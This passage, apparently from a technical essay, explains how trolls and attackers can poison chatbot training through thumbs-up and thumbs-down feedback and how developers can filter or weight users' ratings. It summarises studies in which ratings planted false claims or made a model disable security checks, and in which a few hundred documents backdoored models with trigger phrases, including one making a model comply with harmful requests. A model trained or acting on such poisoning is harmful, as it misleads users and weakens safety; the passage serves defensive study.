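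SafetyMix models casual vandalism better than planned attacks. Its trolls act independently and have no favourite subject, so the benchmark doesn't include a small group that agrees on a target. Each user labels only about ten messages. Trolls make up half of all users in the main experiments, which is probably far too many. Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of the messages from BlenderBot 3's users to be poor, and 42 percent of those, or about 13 percent of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Many rude people also rate honestly.

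### Planting a claim with ordinary ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested whether a user who could only send prompts and rate replies could plant a false claim in a chatbot. They prompted the chatbot so that it sometimes made a false statement, then gave the false replies a thumbs up and the normal ones a thumbs down. They mixed these ratings with a public dataset of rated replies to represent other users' feedback. After training the chatbot on the mix with KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, they questioned it without the wording that had prompted the false statement.

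In the main experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples to promote a false claim about an invented animal. The original model chose this claim over a true statement 5 percent of the time. After training, it chose the claim 51 or 65 percent of the time, depending on how the attacker had prompted it. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The models' scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer relying on such a test would have missed the attack.

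Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation. Random guessing between two options would pick the false claim half the time, so 65 percent is only a mild preference. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, models trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples gave their normal answers, even when the attacker had supplied 40 percent of the data. In a preliminary run, 16 percent of the answers were poisoned, but the attacker had supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, and few attackers could supply half of a chatbot's feedback.

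Insecure code was the exception. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model switched off a standard security check in 60 percent of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, developers should worry more about attacks that encourage bad habits than about those that plant false facts, such as invented animals.

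The attacker's lack of control over the text also seems to weaken the attack considerably. When the researchers wrote the false statements directly into the training data, again as 10 percent of 2,000 examples, the model repeated them in 93 percent of open-ended answers. With the same number of examples, an attacker working through the chatbot could shift multiple-choice answers but not open-ended answers about the invented animal.

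The models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the simulated training had no filter to remove the attacker's marks. The researchers also got GPT-5 to produce the false statements about 43 percent of the time, but they didn't train it. With DPO, a method that learns from pairs of replies, the false claim appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but it looks much weaker. It is still unknown whether the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

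### Why honest ratings may not dilute the attack

In the financial news experiment, a large volume of honest feedback did not outweigh a small number of false marks. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent before training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

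Hillel and colleagues' hypothesis is that the poisoned marks all push the model the same way, while honest marks are scattered over other subjects and hardly affect the false claim in either direction. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose each poisoned mark raises the model's preference for the claim by one unit, and each honest mark on some other subject shifts it by 0.01 units, up or down at random. The poisoned marks add 100 units. The honest ones mostly cancel each other, and their combined effect is typically about

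0.01 × √10,000 = 1 unit

But if each honest mark on the same question lowered the preference by one unit, 100 of them would undo the attack. The experiment's clean data came from a general dataset, so the results don't show how many honest marks on the poisoned subject would actually be needed.

If the hypothesis is right, the trolls' share of the feedback on each subject matters more than their share of all feedback, so trolls have good reason to choose subjects that few other people ask about.

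Research on other kinds of training data suggests the same thing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

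They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers use flags. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The figure of 250 can't be applied to thumbs. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote every word of the poisoned examples, and their attacks worked only when the trigger was present. Honest data almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't counteract what the model learns from those examples. A false claim about a well-known subject would be harder to teach because honest data would contradict it. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the attacks, and the researchers didn't test whether attacks planted during the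 first stage of training would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. Still, both studies give developers a reason not to rely on a large volume of feedback for protection. As a chatbot becomes more popular, an attacker may need no more false ratings than before and has more honest ones to hide them among.

### What an attacker can do with thumbs-downs alone

Hillel and colleagues used thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs together, so their results don't show what thumbs-downs alone would have done. We can still work out part of the effect. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so when training makes one reply less likely, others become more likely.

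Thumbs-downs are well suited to suppressing an answer, but they can plant a particular false one only if there are few alternatives. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, evades it 20 percent of the time and gives a particular false answer 10 percent of the time. If false thumbs-downs cut the weight of the correct answer to a tenth and the other two keep their proportions, the replies become 19 percent correct, 54 percent evasive and 27 percent false. The attacker has suppressed the truth but has mostly produced evasion. If the chatbot had only two possible answers, starting at 90 percent correct and 10 percent false, the same cut would raise the false one to 53 percent. Real training needn't keep the other replies in proportion, but the general point holds.

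Unfortunately, some important choices have few alternatives. A program either checks a security certificate or doesn't, and a chatbot either refuses a dangerous request or helps with it, so flags on refusals need checking.

A simulation of Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, offers some evidence on attackers who only mark good things down. Volunteers write notes correcting posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. Some of these were saboteurs, who marked down notes that were good enough to publish and rated the rest honestly.

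The algorithm ignores raters who match its own verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter excluded most of the saboteurs until they made up about 12 percent of raters. Beyond that point, they changed the verdicts even without coordinating, so the filter no longer excluded them and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

In other simulations, the saboteurs marked down only the helpful notes that leaned one way politically. When they made up about 20 percent of raters, they suppressed all of those notes and almost none of the other side's. When the honest raters had biases of their own, far fewer saboteurs were enough, as few as 5 percent of raters in the worst case.

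These percentages don't carry over to chatbots, because many people rate the same note, while a chatbot's reply may have only one reader, and the simulated raters are simpler than real ones. But any filter that compares each user with the majority will stop working on subjects where attackers are the majority. Comparing users with trusted labels avoids this, as long as the labels cover the subject. Truong and colleagues also point out that a targeted attack leaves a trace, because the number of published notes drops for only one side. A developer could look for subjects where the share of thumbs-downs has suddenly risen.

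### False reports on other platforms

Email providers have dealt with false feedback for much longer than chatbot developers. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. A more focused attack blocked particular legitimate emails. As in most poisoning research, the attacker wrote the messages.

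Spammers have also voted to mark their own mail as legitimate. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a spammer over phony accounts that marked his companies' messages as "not spam". Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where spammers were using hijacked accounts for the same purpose. By grouping accounts, they identified 1.1 million that looked compromised. Bursztein (2018), who worked on the problem at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that Gmail faced at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Like gaslight trolls, these spammers supply bad material and vouch for it, but they do it for profit.

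On social media, the usual abuse is reporting good material as bad, which is closer to a false thumbs-down. Meta calls this *mass reporting* and defines it as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. Earlier that year, according to BusinessWorld, the company had removed E47, a Vietnamese group that urged its members to report posts they disliked. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) described a network in Bolivia, linked to the government, that combined mass reporting with fake accounts.

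Bursztein concluded from such cases that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content." That may be too strong for chatbots. A false report on Facebook can remove an opponent's post within days, while a false flag on a chatbot's answer has no effect on the chatbot until the next round of training. None of these cases involved a chatbot, but governments and companies that have paid people to file false reports would have similar reasons to influence what a popular chatbot tells people about them.

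Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from an attack is behind it, because attackers sometimes promote innocent content to get it punished. Similarly, if a developer responds to a suspicious burst of flags by discarding every flag on the subject, trolls can silence honest complaints by adding their own.

### How many accounts, and whose

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study needed only one account. Bursztein recommends limiting how many marks each user can contribute to training, which would force the attacker to use more. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X, estimates that an account with a verified phone number costs about $3 a month and the labour for each rating about 5 cents. With a limit of ten marks per user, 200 poisoned marks would take 20 accounts and cost about $70. The limit would therefore stop a lone vandal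 but do little to deter an attacker with a budget.

Random sampling raises an attacker's costs much more. X now asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes and recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the full score, X doesn't display the note as helpful. An attacker can't choose who is in the sample, so if it includes 1 percent of users, the attacker needs 100 times as many accounts. In the chatbot example, that would be 2,000 accounts at about $6,000 a month. A chatbot developer could likewise ask random users for ratings and compare them with volunteered ratings on each subject. Selvam and colleagues also describe two of X's other safeguards, which search for accounts that tend to rate the same notes and check whether a score depends on the most active 0.1 percent of raters.

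The age of an account is weak evidence that its owner is honest. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their makers were probably storing them for later use as aged accounts. Hijacked accounts are even harder to recognise, because they come with a real person's history.

Organised groups of real people may be the hardest to deal with. Gleicher wrote that the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. Most of its members might have passed a check that they were human, and a filter based on their past flags would have missed them if they had rated honestly until the campaign began. In such cases the developer has to check the content of the flagged replies.

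The table matches attackers with defences that could work against them.

| Attacker | What the log would show | Defence that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Marks that match trusted labels little more often than chance | Collect more ratings and give this user's less weight |
| Vandal who reverses most marks | Frequent disagreement with trusted labels on all subjects | Discard everything from this user |
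| User who flags every reply | Nothing but thumbs-downs | Limit the marks per user, or ignore users who never vary |
| User who coaxes out bad replies and likes them | Thumbs-ups on replies that break the developer's policy | Check liked replies against policy, or train only on thumbs-downs |
| One account planting a claim | Many marks on one subject | Limit the marks per user |
| Many fake accounts with one owner | Accounts that rate the same subjects in the same way | Search for accounts that rate alike, and compare their marks with those of randomly chosen users |
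| Real people in a campaign | Good records, then a burst of flags on one subject | Have annotators check that subject before training |
| Group that flags only one side's real mistakes | Accurate flags, nearly all about one side | Have annotators look for the same mistakes on the other side |
| Patient attacker who spreads marks over many accounts and months | Possibly nothing unusual | Question the new model on sensitive subjects before release |

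## Filtering flags by the user's record

When a user flags a reply that a model predicts people would like, either the user or the model could be wrong. If this happens with nine of the user's ten flags, the user is more likely to be wrong than the model. User-level filtering relies on this reasoning. Ju and colleagues tested several versions of this filtering on SafetyMix, and Meta applied one to the real BlenderBot 3 ratings.

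### Predicting each mark from the others

Trusted labels cover only a small share of the replies that users rate. The developer can check the rest with *cross-validation*, which uses the users' own marks. Suppose a developer has 60,000 rated replies and divides them into three *folds* of 20,000. The developer trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on two of the folds. It learns to predict from the conversation and the reply whether the user gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It then predicts the marks in the third fold, and the developer compares these predictions with what users clicked. Two more rounds, each with a new classifier and a different fold held out, give every mark a prediction from a model that never trained on it.

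Holding the marks out is necessary because a large model can memorise its training data. A classifier trained on a false flag might reproduce it, making the flag appear correct. If the classifier hasn't seen the flag, its prediction depends on how people rated similar replies. For the same reason, it makes sense to keep all of one user's marks in the same fold. Otherwise, if a troll flags 30 accurate answers about the same vaccine, about 20 of those flags will be in the training data in each round and will make the other ten look plausible.

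The classifier produces a probability, so a mark can be more or less suspect. The score *f* is the probability the classifier gave to the mark the user left. If the classifier gives a reply a 90 percent chance of a thumbs-up and the user clicks thumbs-down, *f* is 0.1.

The developer also has to decide how low a score is too low, usually by trying several thresholds on a *validation set*, a group of examples kept aside for choosing settings. Ju and colleagues take their validation labels from the same mix of helpers and trolls, so they train a new classifier on the filtered training data, use it to filter the validation set, and train the final classifier with both filtered sets. This requires no trusted labels, but the remaining validation examples will agree with the classifier partly because a classifier selected them. Choosing the threshold with a few hundred trusted labels would be safer.

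Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, objects that cross-validation takes a lot of computation, since the developer has to train a language model several times before the real training starts. The extra computation matters less when the classifier is much smaller than the chatbot. The classifier Meta chose for BlenderBot 3x had 400 million parameters, and the chatbot had 175 billion.

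### From suspect marks to suspect users

The simplest filter drops every mark whose score falls below the threshold, regardless of who left it. A variant flips these marks instead, so a suspect thumbs-down becomes a thumbs-up. Flipping keeps more data, and if a troll reverses 80 percent of labels, flipping that troll's marks makes 80 percent of them correct.

Flipping suits choices between two replies better than it suits a lone thumbs-down. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) treats removal and correction as the two ways to clean *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two replies. Flipping such a choice marks the other reply as better, which is a reasonable guess if the original choice was wrong. Flipping a lone thumbs-down turns a complaint into praise that nobody gave. If the complaint was right, the developer will train the chatbot to repeat the fault, whereas dropping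 the flag would lose only one example.

A user-level filter instead calculates the share of each user's marks that contradict the predictions, and drops all marks from users above a chosen limit. Ju and colleagues also combined the two filters, removing the worst users and then the suspect marks of those who remained.

Their last option is a soft score that doesn't require a verdict on the user:

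score = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the user's other examples)

Here *f(x)* is the score of the mark in question, and *g* is the average score of the user's other marks. The number *α* (alpha) sets how much the single mark counts, from 0, where only the user's other marks matter, to 1, where they have no effect.

Suppose the classifier gives a flag a score of f = 0.4. Let α be 0.5, and let the developer keep marks with a combined score of at least 0.5. If the user's other marks average 0.85, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.625, and the developer keeps the flag. If they average 0.25, the combined score is 0.325, and the developer drops it. The two users may have flagged the same reply for the same reason, but the developer accepts a flag from the second user only if f is at least 0.75.

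The filter therefore tolerates some false flags from a user with a good record, and a patient attacker can exploit this. If an account has 20 honest marks scoring 0.9 each, it can add four false flags scoring 0.2 each, and under the settings above the developer will keep all four. A fifth lowers the account's average enough that all five are rejected. Making five honest marks for each false flag is little work for someone with a hundred accounts. A larger α makes the attack harder, but it also removes more of the surprising flags that reliable people leave.

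### Results on SafetyMix

In the main SafetyMix experiment, the classifier trained on 200 messages, about ten from each user. Half the users were trolls who reversed 80 percent of their labels, so about 40 percent of all the labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues then measured how often the classifier misjudged new messages.

| Filter | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Best single-example filter | 19% |
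| User and example filters together | 12% |
| Perfect knowledge | 8% |

The combined filter achieved 19 of the 23 points of improvement that perfect knowledge would have allowed, compared with 12 for the best single-example filter. User-level filtering has an advantage here because helpers and trolls have very different records, even when a mediocre classifier judges their labels. A helper gets all ten labels right, while a troll typically gets two right.

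The error rates are more useful for comparing filters than for judging the classifier. According to Ilagan, the test set contained 900 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones. If the error rates are plain averages over that set, a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 10 percent, lower than the best filtered result.

When none of the users were trolls, filtering raised the error by up to two points, because every example it removed was a good one. That is a small increase to accept if half the users might be trolls, but it is harder to justify for a product whose users are nearly all sincere. A developer should therefore use trusted labels to estimate how much trolling there is before turning the filter on.

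User-level filters increased the error when the trolls were gaslight trolls, who mark only unsafe messages and call them all safe. The error was 21 percent without a filter and at least 28 percent with one, probably because these trolls supplied most of the labels on unsafe messages. About 10 percent of SafetyMix's message pool is unsafe. If helpers' messages follow that rate, every 100 messages they label include ten unsafe ones, all marked correctly, while every 100 that gaslight trolls label are all unsafe and all marked safe. A classifier trained on the mixture learns to label unsafe messages as safe. Its predictions then match the trolls' labels and contradict those of the helpers who reported something unsafe, so the filter removes those helpers.

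Something similar could happen with refusals. If most people who rate a refusal are annoyed by it, the classifier will learn to predict a thumbs-down on every refusal. A user who gives a thumbs-up to several proper refusals will then get a bad record. To catch this, a developer can group the filter's decisions by type of reply and compare each group with trusted labels. The problem would barely affect overall accuracy, because refusals are a small share of all replies.

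The same reversal would affect every subject if there were enough trolls. If trolls reverse 80 percent of their labels, wrong labels outnumber right ones once trolls make up more than 62.5 percent of users. Ilagan argues that a coordinated group could overwhelm cross-validation in this way, since the method depends on having plenty of helpers who agree with one another. He didn't test that directly because he lacked the computing power to run Ju and colleagues' method. Instead, he compared his own alternative, a statistical technique called latent class analysis, with a simple majority vote.

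### Results on real feedback

Ju and colleagues repeated the comparison on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's deployment and reported similar results. This helps confirm that the method does not depend on the regular behaviour of simulated trolls, although the sample is too small to distinguish between filters that perform almost equally well.

Xu and colleagues ran a larger test using 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on BlenderBot 3's replies. They trained a reward model on 84 percent of the marks. When they applied user-level filtering and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. Its accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones hardly changed (79.4 to 79.7 percent).

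On real feedback, filtering removed about 7 percent of the reward model's errors, compared with about 60 percent for the best filter on SafetyMix. Some of the gain on real feedback may be luck, because Meta set aside only about 1,800 crowdworker judgements for testing and counted only examples on which all three annotators agreed. That rule also excludes contested replies, where filtering matters most. Training on crowdworkers' labels alone gave 88.8 percent accuracy, so filtering users' feedback worked less well than paying people for better labels.

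One would expect a smaller gain if most of the false flags came from sincere users. Someone who makes scattered mistakes or has unusual tastes doesn't have as bad a record as a SafetyMix troll, so removing the users with the worst records leaves most of the errors in place.

When Xu and colleagues trained the full BlenderBot 3x, they added a filter based on users' conduct. A reward model and a safety classifier labelled the bot's replies good or bad, and the team discarded replies labelled good if they were to users who had written unsafe messages. This handles cases where a user goads the chatbot into a foul reply that is then wrongly labelled good. Discarding the same users' thumbs-downs would have been a mistake, because crowdworkers had found flags from hostile conversations to be right about as often as other flags.

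### Short records and new accounts

SafetyMix gives every user about ten labels, but real users leave fewer. The BlenderBot 3 conversations that contained any marks had about two each. People who came back several times will have left more, but many records must consist of one or two clicks.

The table shows how this affects a user-level filter, assuming the classifier's predictions are right 80 percent of the time, helpers are always right and trolls reverse 80 percent of their marks. The filter drops any user whose marks contradict the predictions more than half the time.

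| Marks per user | Share of helpers dropped | Share of trolls kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 6% | 19% |
| 11 | 1% | 10% |

With one mark per user, the method is the same as a single-example filter, but with 11 it rarely hurts a helper. The calculation assumes the classifier's mistakes are independent, which favours the method. If a helper rates only answers about tax law, the classifier may make the same mistake every time, and a longer record then makes the helper look worse.

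Filtering can help even when each user's record is short. In *Vox Populi*, Dekel and Shamir showed in theory and in experiments that removing the people who look worst can improve a dataset in which each person supplies only a handful of labels, too few to judge any one of them reliably. The developer will misjudge many individuals but be right on average. That is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, but it would be a poor reason to suspend someone's account.

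A developer can check whether users' records are too short by repeating the cross-validation with a different random division into folds. If many of the users dropped the first time are kept the second time, the selection depends on chance. Requiring at least ten marks before using anyone's flags would fix that, but the developer would then learn only from the users who give the most feedback.

When an account makes its first mark, there are no other marks from which to calculate *g*, so the developer has to supply a default. A low default blocks flags from newcomers, while a high one lets in a troll who opens a new account for each flag, or who returns under another name after the filter has caught the first. With a default of 0.7 and the settings used earlier, any first flag that scores 0.3 or more gets through.

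Batch training is a partial solution, since the developer can hold a new user's flags until a later batch and see what else that person submits. If trolls evade the filter by changing accounts, the developer should see an unusually large share of the accepted flags on a subject coming from accounts with no history, often soon after older accounts that had flagged the same kind of answer failed the filter.

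*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a faster way to build a record. The system shows a user two replies to the same request, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one, and the user picks the better reply. Someone who keeps choosing the weaker model's reply is probably careless or dishonest. A majority of trolls can corrupt a classifier trained on users' marks, but they can't corrupt this evidence because it comes from a known difference between the models. However, the weaker model will sometimes give the better reply, and an attacker who can recognise good answers can choose correctly until they want to lie.

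### When the user is right and the prediction is wrong

Cross-validation treats an unusual mark as a probable error, even when the mark is a correction that nobody else has made. For example, most users will like a confident, well-organised answer that gives the wrong dose for a rare drug. The classifier will therefore predict a thumbs-up, and the one pharmacist who flags the answer will contradict the prediction.

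In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) studied cross-validated filters for ordinary classification tasks, such as identifying land cover from satellite measurements. They warned that a correct exception to a general rule can look just like a labelling error. To measure how much good data the filters discarded, they deliberately corrupted some labels and checked what the filters removed.

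In one test on land cover, researchers gave false labels to about 106 of 3,063 training examples. Three classifiers voted on each example, and a filter that followed the majority removed 569, including about 101 of the false ones. Roughly four out of five removals were therefore examples that the researchers had left alone, though some of those may have been wrong to begin with. Even so, a simple classifier trained on the filtered data scored 87.3 percent, against 84.2 percent without filtering. Discarding those examples did little harm, presumably because plenty of similar ones remained, but there wouldn't be plenty of flags similar to the pharmacist's.

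A stricter rule, which removed an example only when all three classifiers contradicted its label, removed about 266 examples, including 92 of the false ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend this *consensus filter* when data are scarce and the majority version when data are plentiful. Chatbots get many thumbs on popular subjects and few on obscure ones, so a developer could reasonably use the majority filter for the former and the consensus filter for the latter. But the consensus filter works much less well as errors become more common. When the experiment was meant to make about 40 percent of the land-cover labels false, the filter kept two thirds of the false labels.

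Filtering kept accuracy near its original level on all five of Brodley and Friedl's datasets when up to 20 percent of labels were false, but on only two of them at 30 percent. Crowdworkers disagreed with about 30 percent of BlenderBot 3 users' likes and flags combined. The comparison is loose, because satellite measurements are much simpler than conversations and these filters ignored who supplied each label. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect cross-validation to filter thumbs data this noisy well enough without user records or trusted labels.

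Filtering by a user's record can also penalize people for leaving flags rather than likes. Crowdworkers agreed with about 90 percent of BlenderBot 3 users' likes but only about half of their flags. If a classifier judged replies exactly as the crowdworkers did, someone who left ten likes would typically contradict it once, and someone who left ten flags would contradict it five times. A filter that allowed every user the same number of contradictions would therefore remove many people just because they left flags. It would be fairer to compare each user with others who left the same kind of mark and, where possible, picked the same reason from the menu. Without this adjustment, the share of flags in the data should fall sharply after filtering.

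Replacing the classifier with a stronger language model would reduce mistakes, but the model could still reject flags on the kind of fault that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found models often miss without a user's comment.

The best way to check the filter is to have annotators with the right expertise review a random sample of the flags it discarded. These should be right much less often than the flags it kept. If they are right nearly as often, the filter is mostly discarding useful data. The sample should include extra flags from subjects where the filter removes an unusually large share, because if the classifier misjudges a subject, the wrongly discarded flags will cluster there. If users keep reporting the same fault through several versions of the chatbot, that also suggests their corrections never reach training.

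### Honest users with unpopular views

Some users disagree with the majority because they want something different. For example, a chatbot might treat spellings common in Nigerian English as mistakes and correct them. Nigerian users flag these corrections, but most other users who see them think they are fine. The classifier learns the majority's view and predicts a thumbs-up for the corrections.

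User-level filtering harms users whose preferences the classifier predicts poorly more than single-example filtering would. Suppose a Nigerian user leaves ten marks, four of them on spelling. The classifier's predictions contradict those four and, through ordinary error, two of the others. Six contradictions out of ten exceed a 50 percent limit, so the user loses all ten marks, including the four that the classifier agreed with. The next version of the classifier will then train on fewer marks from Nigerian users and predict their preferences even less accurately.

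Research on paid annotation shows that a developer's choice of whose judgements to keep can greatly affect the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's judgements. Removing the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

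Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers often don't express a real opinion, and they see this as a reason to filter. Their consistency test is also less likely than cross-validation to exclude people with minority views, because someone who consistently holds an unpopular view would pass it but fail a test of agreement with other people. A chatbot developer therefore has reason to check whether a user rates similar replies in similar ways before counting disagreement with the classifier as a sign of bad faith. This check won't expose a consistent troll, so it can't replace the others.

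*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Anthropic banned a small number of annotators who did very poor work but otherwise did not filter annotators by whether they agreed with one another. The company hoped that a varied dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller one checked more thoroughly. Anthropic had chosen those annotators partly for the sophistication of their conversations, so a developer who accepts ratings from anyone with an account has less reason to assume good faith.

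A filter that removes minority views would drop users from some groups more often than others. A developer can check for this by comparing how often the filter drops users by language, region and subject, and then having annotators from the affected group judge some of the discarded flags. General-purpose annotators might share the majority's view and approve of every removal. User information for the comparison is hard to get where a company has separated feedback from accounts for privacy, but the conversation itself usually reveals the language and subject.

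Developers can also limit a person's influence without dropping that person. Dekel and Shamir (2009) tested this in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, using Reuters news articles and 99 simulated users who each labelled articles on a single topic. Malicious users flipped all their labels. When false labels were fairly few, an algorithm that limited each user's influence often removed at least 60 percent of the extra error those labels caused. When more than 35 percent of labels were false, it did no better than an algorithm with no protection.

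## Weighting users by how reliable they prove

Cross-validation compares a user's mark with a model's prediction. When several people have rated the same reply, a developer can instead compare their marks with one another and give more weight to the more reliable users. Weighting lets the developer count a person's marks partially, whereas a filter can only keep or drop them.

### How much each rating should count

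Suppose a user judges replies correctly with probability *p*, whether the reply is good or bad. A flag from that user is then p/(1 − p) times as likely on a bad reply as on a good one. If users make their errors independently, the ratios for several users multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each user gets a vote with the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

| User | Chance of being right | Weight |
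|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 2.20 |
| Slightly better than chance | 60% | 0.41 |
| Random | 50% | 0 |
| Consistent liar | 10% | −2.20 |

The developer totals the weights of the users who flagged the reply, does the same for those who liked it, and accepts the verdict with the larger total. A liar's weight is negative, so a thumbs-up from a liar counts as evidence that the reply is bad. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) derives the same kind of weighted vote from a more general model.

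Suppose one user who is right 90 percent of the time flags a reply, and four users who are right 60 percent of the time like it. The flag counts for 2.20 and the likes for 4 × 0.405 = 1.62, so the flag wins, although it would lose a simple majority vote four to one. It would take six of the less reliable users to outvote the reliable one.

If good and bad replies are equally common, the dislikes win narrowly, and the reply has a 64 percent chance of being bad. But if 83 percent of replies are good, as crowdworkers judged for BlenderBot 3, the developer should add log(0.83/0.17) = 1.59 to the likes' side, which lowers that chance to 27 percent.

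The formula also needs adjusting for users who make one kind of error more than the other. If *a* is the chance that a user marks a good reply bad and *b* is the chance that they mark a bad reply good, a flag has weight log((1 − b)/a) and a like has weight log((1 − a)/b). Someone who flags everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so their flags have weight log 1 = 0. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this adjusted version the *two-coin* model and the version with equal error rates the *one-coin* model. Thumbs feedback needs the two-coin model because users' likes were right far more often than their flags.

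The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the derivation. If one person runs 20 accounts that each look 60 percent reliable, the formula gives them a combined weight of 8.1, even though they express only one person's opinion. Honest people's errors can also coincide. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets were systematic and leaned in one direction.

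### Estimating reliability without the right answers

To use these weights, the developer needs to know *p* for each user. Surprisingly, how often users agree with one another can be enough.

Take three users who have rated many of the same replies. Two are right 90 percent of the time, so they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of replies. The third is right 60 percent of the time and agrees with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent. A developer who sees only the three rates of agreement can work backwards, because for any two users

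agreement = ½ + ½ × (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Three pairs give three equations for three unknowns, and the solution is 90, 90 and 60 percent.

Real users share too few replies to solve the equations pair by pair. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method that uses all the ratings at once. They were interested in errors in patients' medical records, where the true answer is often unavailable. For thumbs, the method would work as follows:

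1. Guess which replies are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each user's error rates from them.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is good, as in the weighted vote.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is *expectation-maximisation*, or EM, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". *Latent class analysis*, which Ilagan applied to trolls, fits essentially the same model. It sorts replies into two clusters and estimates how often each user gives a thumbs-down in each cluster. It doesn't use the text of the replies, so it doesn't need a language model.

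A user with a short record can get too much weight. For example, a user who has been right three times out of three would get p = 1 and an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary correct mark and one imaginary wrong mark to the record, which gives this user odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 1.39.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) reports that the method's error rate is exponentially small if the model's assumptions hold, but that the method can do badly when they are wrong, while majority voting is more robust. A developer should therefore look closely at any subject where the two methods give different answers.

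### When most of the raters are trolls

Ilagan tested latent class analysis on 200 messages whose correct labels were known. He assigned each message at random to five of 50 simulated users, so each user labelled about 20. Helpers made errors 5 percent of the time. Trolls made up 50 or 90 percent of the users and corrupted 80 or 95 percent of their labels, either by reversing them or by choosing at random.

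Latent class analysis recovered the labels very accurately when 90 percent of users were trolls who reversed 95 percent of their labels. Majority voting failed in that case because most of the labels were reversed. When the same share of users were trolls who labelled at random, latent class analysis did badly, sometimes worse than majority voting.

A troll who reverses 95 percent of labels has a weight of −2.94, so their ratings are as informative as those of a helper with a weight of +2.94. But a troll who picks 95 percent of labels at random has a weight of only 0.10. With 45 such trolls among 50 users, about 58 percent of messages would have no helper among their five raters. For those messages, no method could do much better than guessing the labels from the ratings alone.

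Ilagan concludes that developers should keep consistent liars and flip their labels. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, found some support for this in simulations with 100 workers. When the workers who always lied also labelled the most, removing the 15 most suspicious workers increased the EM method's errors by about half, because the lies had been giving it useful information.

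But flipping gives trolls another way to cheat. A troll could lie until their account's weight is −2.20 and then flag false answers they want to keep. The developer would count these correct flags as approval. For a public chatbot, treating negative weights as zero is safer, at least for accounts whose marks affect sensitive subjects. The developer loses some information but no longer has to assume that users who have lied will continue to do so.

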